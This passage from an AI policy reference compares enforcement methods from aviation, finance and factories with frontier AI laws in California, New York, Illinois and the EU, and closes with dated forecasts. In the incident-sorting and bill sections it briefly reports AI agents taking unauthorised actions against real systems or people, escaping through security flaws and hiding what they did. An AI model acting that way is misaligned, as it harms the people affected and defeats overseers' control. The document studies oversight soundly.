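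A hammer makes an agency work faster but not more carefully. Chemical Waste Management and others challenged the rule the EPA finished in May 1990, and a court found that some of its treatment standards didn't deal with all the dangerous substances in the waste, so the EPA had to reconsider them. Legislators also need a fallback harsh enough to worry the industry but not so harsh that they would cancel it at the last moment. A ban on burying untreated waste met that test. A legislature seems less likely to let a ban on all new AI models take effect because an agency was late with a form.

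### Paying people to report

Outsiders cannot detect some violations, so a few American laws pay insiders to reveal them. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes a fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and usually keeps 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Under a programme that Congress created in 2010, the SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million.

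Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to find out who exposed each one. In health care, where whistleblowers can claim rewards because the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs in many other ways, but it isn't obvious why its employees would otherwise expose nearly three times the share of frauds.

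In the same study, 82% of the employees whose names became public said that their employer had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. Many of them would have had a legal claim for retaliation, but a lawsuit takes years and may not restore a career. A large reward can compensate employees for that risk, which a right to sue often can't do.

Evidence from the False Claims Act suggests that larger rewards for whistleblowers don't mainly attract bad tips, which is the usual objection to paying them. Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) studied cases after appeal court decisions had made rewards more or less generous. Larger rewards brought more lawsuits, the Justice Department investigated the cases for longer, and a greater share ended in settlements. If the extra cases had been mostly frivolous, officials would probably have dismissed them quickly.

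A regulator that opens a channel for whistleblowers can still receive many unhelpful tips. The SEC received about 25,000 whistleblower tips in its 2024 financial year, more than 14,000 of them from two people. The agency also has to act on the good tips. Before its reward programme existed, the financial analyst Harry Markopolos warned it repeatedly from 2000 onwards that Bernard Madoff was running a fraud. The SEC examined Madoff's business several times but didn't uncover the scheme, which collapsed in 2008 when Madoff ran out of money. Rewards would have made little difference, because the agency already had the information.

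Paying whistleblowers a share of the penalty also works only where penalties are large. Someone who helped the SEC collect $100 million could receive $10 million to $30 million. The same share of a $1 million fine would be $100,000 to $300,000, which might be less than a well-paid AI researcher earns in a year.

### Protecting people who admit mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

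The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then asked pilots to report such near misses. Many were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System removes names and other identifying details from the reports before sharing information from them, and issues alerts about hazards. It has received more than two million reports.

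Reporters also get limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it may still record the violation, but it won't fine the person or suspend their licence if they reported it to NASA within ten days. The protection covers only inadvertent violations, and it doesn't apply if the FAA has found the person in violation within the previous five years. NASA doesn't keep reports of crimes or accidents confidential. These limits stop people from using a report to escape punishment for deliberate violations.

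The system is widely admired, and regulators in medicine and the railways have copied parts of it. But nobody has a good estimate of how many accidents it has prevented. Flying became much safer over the same decades for many reasons, including better aircraft, radar and training. NASA warns that the number of reports doesn't show how often a problem occurs, because reporting is voluntary.

Immunity is riskier when it covers a company instead of an individual. The FAA has a separate programme under which airlines can avoid fines by disclosing violations and correcting them immediately. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed required inspections for fuselage cracks on 46 aircraft. The FAA supervisor responsible for the airline let it keep flying many of them for several more days. Inspectors who objected eventually took the matter to Congress, and the FAA proposed a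 $10.2 million fine a year after the disclosure. The Transportation Department's inspector general blamed an overly collaborative relationship between the FAA office and the airline.

A pilot who reports a misheard instruction lets others learn from the mistake and usually has nothing to gain from repeating it. But a company can save money by continuing a violation it has reported, so immunity needs to end if the violation continues. Protected reporting of AI incidents would face the same problem, since a developer might disclose a weak safeguard and leave it in place.

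### Requiring a plan

Regulators usually tell a company either what equipment to use or what result to achieve. Under management-based regulation, they instead require the company to study its own risks, write a plan to reduce them, and follow that plan. SB 53's duty to write and follow a safety framework is closest to this type.

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, explain that this approach makes sense when companies differ a lot and the harm is hard to measure. If companies are much alike, a regulator can find one good method and require everyone to use it. If it can easily measure the harm, it can set a limit and let each company decide how to meet it. When neither is true, both methods work poorly, and the companies' own knowledge becomes more useful than the regulator's.

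Food safety is one of their examples. Nobody can test every piece of meat for bacteria, so American meat plants must work out where contamination could enter their process, set a limit at each of those points (such as a minimum cooking temperature), keep records and correct any failure. An inspector can check whether the analysis makes sense and whether the records match what happens in the plant.

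Inspectors have a demanding job under this approach. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that regulators have to be involved at several stages of production, and that it is often unclear what counts as "good management". A company whose interests match the public's will probably plan well with little supervision. Where reducing a risk costs the company more than it saves, somebody has to check that the company carries out its plan.

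Compliance with a safety rule can go largely unchecked, as it did at BP's refinery in Texas City. A 1992 federal rule required refineries to analyse and manage the hazards of their processes. In March 2005, an explosion at the Texas City refinery killed 15 workers and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, found serious failures in how BP had applied the rule. It also found that in the ten years before the explosion, the federal workplace regulator had carried out only nine of its most thorough planned inspections under the rule nationwide, and none at a refinery.

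The best statistical evidence comes from laws on toxic chemicals. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, 14 American states began requiring factories to study their use of these chemicals and plan how to reduce it. Most of these laws didn't require factories to carry out their plans. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared factories in those states with factories elsewhere, using data from about 31,000 plants. Factories that had to plan cut their toxic releases by roughly 30% more than the others, and were more likely to change their processes to use fewer toxic chemicals.

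That is a large effect for a law that mostly required thinking and paperwork. It makes sense if managers had never looked for savings, since a factory that wastes less of a chemical also buys less of it. But the effect lasted only about six years. Factories may have run out of cheap improvements, or they may have started copying the previous year's plan. If they had run out, the states would have needed firm limits to get further cuts, but if they were copying, the plans might have improved if someone had read them.

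The states that passed these laws may also have had stronger environmental movements, or been about to tighten other rules. Bennear compared each factory with its own past, which removes fixed differences between states but not changes that coincided with the planning laws. Because the factories reported their own releases, some of the apparent improvement could also be a change in reporting. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the figures.

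A planning law may look best in its early years, unlike federal aid for poor children's education, which looked better after ten years than it had at first. Good results from the first frontier AI frameworks would therefore be encouraging, but they wouldn't show that later versions will receive the same care.

### How strong is the evidence?

Random inspection is the only feature here supported by a randomised experiment that tested it alone. Duflo and colleagues' randomised audit experiment in Gujarat supports checking auditors' work, but only as part of a package of changes. Comparison studies support inspecting auditors, supervising banks closely, rewarding whistleblowers and requiring plans. The evidence for automatic fines comes mainly from one well-known programme, as does the evidence for protected reporting from another.

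Evidence from single programmes probably makes those features look more reliable than they are, because researchers study well-known programmes more than others. Economists have written about the acid rain programme for three decades because it went well, while a reporting hotline that nobody called may close without anyone studying it. Investigators also examine disasters such as Texas City thoroughly, so researchers know least about ordinary, mildly disappointing schemes.

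| Feature | Gap it addresses | Strength of evidence | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random inspection | Violations that nobody visits | Strong: randomised inspections cut injuries by about 9%, though extra visits did little in Gujarat | Inspectors can recognise ordinary violations and act on them |
| Inspection of auditors | Auditors who go easy on clients | Moderate: comparison across countries, plus the Gujarat package | Inspectors stay independent and keep their choice of audits secret |
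| Resident inspectors | Problems that arise between visits | Moderate for close supervision of banks; single cases for nuclear plants | The agency behind the inspector is willing to act |
| Continuous measurement with automatic fines | Slow or negotiated enforcement | Limited: one very successful programme with no comparison group | The harm is measurable and someone can check the meter |
| Deadlines with hammers | Regulators who don't write the rules | Limited: a comparison within one law, with unequal deadlines | Industry dislikes the fallback and legislators would let it happen |
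| Rewards for whistleblowers | Violations that only insiders know about | Moderate: comparisons between industries and court rulings | Penalties are large and officials follow up tips |
| Protected reporting | Mistakes and near misses that people hide | Limited: one long-running system with no estimate of accidents prevented | The collector can't punish, and immunity excludes deliberate violations |
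| Required planning | Risks too varied for one fixed rule | Moderate: one large comparison, using self-reported data, with an effect of about six years | Someone checks the plans and keeps them from going stale |

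## What should be expected of the current frontier AI rules?

The evidence for inspections, whistleblower rewards and required planning comes from factories, banks and power plants, and frontier AI differs from all of them. California has already relied on lessons from other fields. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, drew on historical analysis as well as technical research. SB 53 follows the "trust but verify" principle that the report recommended.

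### Do lessons from factories and banks carry over?

A frontier AI rule could work as well as workplace inspections do without anyone being able to show it. Researchers measured the effect of inspections by comparing hundreds of workplaces, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so nobody could repeat that comparison. If these companies had 20 serious incidents a year between them, a rule that cut incidents by 9%, as inspections did for workplace injuries, would prevent about two a year, while the yearly total would typically vary by four or five through chance alone.

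Frontier models also change much faster than most of what inspectors examine. A nuclear reactor runs for decades, so an inspector's knowledge of it stays useful. A developer may replace a model within months, so an auditor could easily sign a report on a model that customers no longer use. Findings about the company should last longer. For example, a safety team that had no power to delay the last release probably can't delay the next one.

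The lack of an agreed measure of risk also rules out fines for each unit of harm, like those in the acid rain programme.

Other findings depend less on the technology. An auditor that its client can replace has a reason to be lenient, whether it measures smoke or reads test logs. Companies tend to read vague duties in ways that suit them, and an agency that relies on their reports misses what they leave out. Likely examples appeared in the first year of frontier AI rules. OpenAI reinterpreted a clause in its own framework after finding it inconvenient, and Cal OES concluded that the Hugging Face attack fell below California's reporting threshold. These cases attracted attention because they were controversial, so they don't show how common such behaviour is.

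The older findings are a safer guide to the direction of an effect than to its size. Auditors should report more honestly if developers no longer choose them, but the improvement may not match the 80% fall in false reports that Gujarat achieved with a package of changes.

### A small circle of experts

A workplace inspector can recognise an unguarded saw without the employer's help, but in frontier AI the companies hold much of the expertise, as Singer and colleagues acknowledge in *Trust but Verify*. The few outsiders who have it often change jobs. Cuéllar helped to lead California's 2025 report, joined the group that wrote *Trust but Verify*, and now works at Anthropic. Michael Chen, another member of the group, has moved to Cal OES, and Dean Ball, one of the group's advisers, has moved to OpenAI.

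These moves aren't evidence of wrongdoing, and Cal OES gains from hiring someone who has studied the law it administers. Research on American bank examiners found no sign that they were lenient with banks in the hope of being hired by them. But there are far more bank examiners than experts on frontier AI regulation. If a state team has four people who can judge a model evaluation and a developer hires one of them, the team loses a quarter of its capacity for that work.

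Auditors will be scarce too. Latham & Watkins expect Illinois's requirements to shrink the pool of candidates significantly in the short term, because accountants may know too little about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. To build up the profession in California, Governor Newsom signed laws in September 2026 that create a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems and a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). But the registry doesn't have to be fully working until 1 January 2029, as de Boer notes in *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*. Illinois's audit requirement begins a year earlier.

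### Five regimes compared

The table rates each regime on features that helped in other industries. A clear trigger lets a company tell whether and when a duty applies to it. Protected reporting means protection for people who warn of a danger or a violation.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | EU rules for general-purpose models | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
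| Clear trigger | Partial: exact size thresholds, but a disputed test for incidents | Partial: same thresholds and test | Partial: same thresholds and test | Partial: market release is clear, but lawyers dispute whether internal models and tests count | Partial: six named companies and fixed dates, but no trigger tied to a model's abilities |
| Rulemaking power | Weak: Cal OES can only accept equivalent federal reporting rules | Strong: the new office can add reporting and publication duties | Weak: the agency can set fees and accept equivalent federal rules | Partial: guidelines and the Code add detail but don't bind courts | Weak: control standards are due, without legal force |
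| Independent verification | None required | None required | Partial: yearly audit from 2028, but the developer picks the auditor | Partial: outside testing with exceptions; the Commission can also test models | Weak: the company picks the auditor, who has no standards yet |
| Access to information | Weak: Cal OES gets summaries and can't demand more | Partial: the office can require more by regulation | Partial: auditors see unredacted material, but the state gets a redacted report | Strong: the Commission can demand documents and access to models | Weak: the Accord gives officials no power to compel answers |
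| Sanctions | Weak: up to $1 million per violation | Weak: up to $1 million, then $3 million | Weak: up to $1 million, then $3 million | Strong: up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and removal from the market | None |
| Protected reporting | Partial: safety staff, but not contractors | Partial: labour law covers employees and contractors, but the act requires no internal channel | Partial: safety staff, with an anonymous internal channel | Partial: a direct channel to the Commission, but no rewards | None announced |

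The state laws rate only "partial" for clear triggers because a company can know that the law covers it and still not know whether it must report an incident. Frequent redrafting adds to the confusion. In July 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) still gave New York's threshold for a catastrophe as 100 people, although the March amendment had changed it to more than 50. A small developer could also miss a change that these specialist lawyers missed.

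New York has the strongest rulemaking power because its office can add duties without returning to the legislature. Neither law firm's account of the Illinois act mentions a comparable power.

Illinois's law does more to protect auditors' independence than the table shows. Latham & Watkins explain that the auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor must also assess whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority, which is harder to fake than meeting minutes. But the developer can hire a more lenient firm the following year. It can also forbid the auditor to take notes or copies, and require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises.

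The Illinois authorities receive only a redacted copy of the audit report. The developer must keep the full version while the model is in use and for five years afterward, so the Attorney General could presumably demand it during an investigation. But an official would first need some other reason to suspect that the redactions hid a problem.

The states' fines rate "weak" because the companies are so large. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the smallest that counts as large, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that revenue. New York's office can also fine a developer $1,000 a day for not filing a disclosure statement, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. This is the closest any state comes to the acid rain programme's automatic fines, because officials can easily tell whether a statement is missing, though the office must hold a hearing first. The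 Accord has no penalties of its own, but the Federal Trade Commission could treat a false claim about an audit as deception.

None of the five regimes appears to offer developers the limited immunity that pilots receive for reporting a near miss.

The EU has the strongest powers but has not yet used the harshest of them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Only the EU required developers to evaluate their models, and only 22% of the provisions found across the 20 jurisdictions were in binding law. Governments had set up bodies to test models but had given almost none of them the power to act on the results.

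Strong European rules might not make up for weak ones elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that a provider can sell the same model everywhere but prepare detailed risk documents only for Europe, because these cost little compared with training a model. The counterargument is that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and making a separate version for each market would be expensive. Both arguments could be right, in which case Americans may benefit from a safeguard that the EU required but not see the report that explains how well it works.

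### The choices California still has to make

*Trust but Verify* identifies three early choices that Singer and colleagues expect to shape how California manages AI risks for years: which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how to sort information about incidents.

SB 53's revenue threshold for coverage is a reasonable guide to which companies can afford to comply, but a poor guide to which are building something dangerous. Research spending would be a better sign of danger, but it is harder to check because a company can dispute which projects count.

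More detailed frameworks would give the public and the Attorney General more to check. If the law set a minimum level of detail, companies would also gain less from vague promises, because every large developer would have to be specific. For example, the law could require each framework to name the tests the company will run, the result that would count as dangerous, and the person who can stop a release. Cal OES can't impose such a minimum under SB 53, so it would have to persuade companies or wait for an amendment.

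Sorting incidents will become more important if California widens its definition of a critical safety incident. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, recorded 19 cases of AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people in ten evaluation runs. At that rate, a developer with 500 similar runs would have about 950 cases to consider. The ten runs may have been unusually eventful, but even a tenth as many cases would be a lot for a small office.

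Officials could group the cases by cause and give priority to any that reached an outside system or involved a model hiding what it did. Grouping would also help with a gap that Gomez and colleagues (2026) found when comparing SB 53 with the EU's AI Act. According to Schwab and colleagues' summary of that study, there is no mechanism for adding up related incidents that each fall below the reporting threshold. A company might not have to report any of fifty small escapes through the same security flaw, even though together they could matter more than one larger incident.

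### Evaluators inside the companies

A California bill would address several of these weaknesses. On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which would place state-assigned evaluators inside large frontier developers. According to Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the bill would also require developers to assess each frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, and would strengthen whistleblower protections.

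The bill would expand incident reporting to cover the loss-of-control incidents of summer 2026. Developers would have to report within 24 hours instead of 15 days, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. Cal OES could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or disclose information about it. A developer would count as large if it spent more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, so the bill would cover well-funded start-ups that earn little. Washenko (2026) also notes in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* that the bill would extend the state's rules to the development of models.

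State assignment has an advantage over the audits in Illinois and under the Accord, because a developer couldn't shop for a lenient evaluator. The evidence from banks gives some reason to expect closer supervision would help. Evaluators inside the company might also have learned of OpenAI's irregular activity in May, two months before the Hugging Face attack. But the resident inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant didn't follow up on the rust on its reactor. Evaluators would need the time and skill to recognise a warning, and a superior willing to act on it.

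With two evaluators at each of six developers, California would need only 12 people, but it would be recruiting from the same small pool as the companies, which can pay more. Rotating evaluators, as the nuclear regulator does, would also be awkward, because an evaluator who moved to another developer would know the first one's secrets. California could instead rotate people between developers and a central office, but it would then need more of them.

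On the same day, California senators introduced a separate package that includes safety standards, emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Singer and colleagues had also urged the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. A moratorium would need to define self-improvement carefully, because AI already writes most of Anthropic's internal code, according to its chief executive. Otherwise, companies would decide for themselves what counts as self-improvement rather than ordinary programming.

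### Six predictions

The six predictions below are this reference's inferences, and no cited source makes them. The percentages are estimates based on judgement. If they are about right, one of the six predictions should turn out to be wrong.

When the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, most large developers will reuse their Californian frameworks with little change. New York asks for more detail, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* treats the two states' framework duties as identical. Companies have good reason to do the same, because reusing a document takes little work and adding promises creates new ways to break the law. Confidence in this prediction is 85%. It fails if, by 31 March 2027, at least half of the large developers have added a new capability threshold, required test or condition for release to the framework they use in New York.

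The White House Accord's control standards, due by 31 January 2027, will mostly require policies, committees and sign-offs, and won't name a test result at which a company must hold back a model (85% confidence). Procedures are easier for companies to agree on than a limit that might stop one of their own releases, and easier for auditors to check. A published standard with such a limit would prove this prediction wrong. If nobody publishes the standards by the end of March, the prediction will remain untested, but that will be some evidence of how open the scheme is.

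There is an 80% chance that Cal OES's first annual summary will record fewer than five critical safety incidents reported by developers. SB 53 requires these summaries from 1 January 2027, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the law. Nearly all the law's incident categories require death, injury or a catastrophe, and the agency has already read the remaining one narrowly. A low number would not show that the models were safe. The summary may not show whether the forecast was right, because the law requires the information to be anonymized and combined. With so few developers, even a short description could identify a company, so Cal OES may publish very little.

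California will probably not enact a law by the end of October 2027 that places state-assigned evaluators inside AI companies. Legislators removed outside audits from both SB 53 and the RAISE Act before passing them, and developers have stronger reasons to resist evaluators they can't choose. Confidence is only 70% because the Hugging Face attack has changed the politics, OpenAI has asked for a stricter law, and Illinois passed an audit requirement. The prediction is wrong if AB 1 or a similar bill becomes law with this provision intact. A version that lets companies choose their own evaluators would support the prediction.

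New York's new office will probably not (75% confidence) have a final regulation in force by the end of 2027 requiring additional information after an incident. The office has no deadline, and it must first recruit staff, register developers and handle their reports. American financial regulators were late with most of their Dodd-Frank rules even though those rules had fixed deadlines. A final rule would count against this prediction, but a proposal still open for comment would not. The office's first report to the Governor and Legislature, due from January 2028, should show whether the office found the existing reports sufficient.

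In Europe, the transition period for models released before August 2025 ends on 2 August 2027. There is a 90% chance that the European Commission will not have announced a fine or restriction over any of these models by 2 February 2028. Providers will have retired many of them, the Commission has already said it will accept some gaps in their records, and the AI Office prefers to start with dialogue. There is about a 75% chance that the Commission will not have fined anyone over any general-purpose model, old or new, by the same date. Its first fine under the Digital Services Act took more than two years, but its inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic could move faster.
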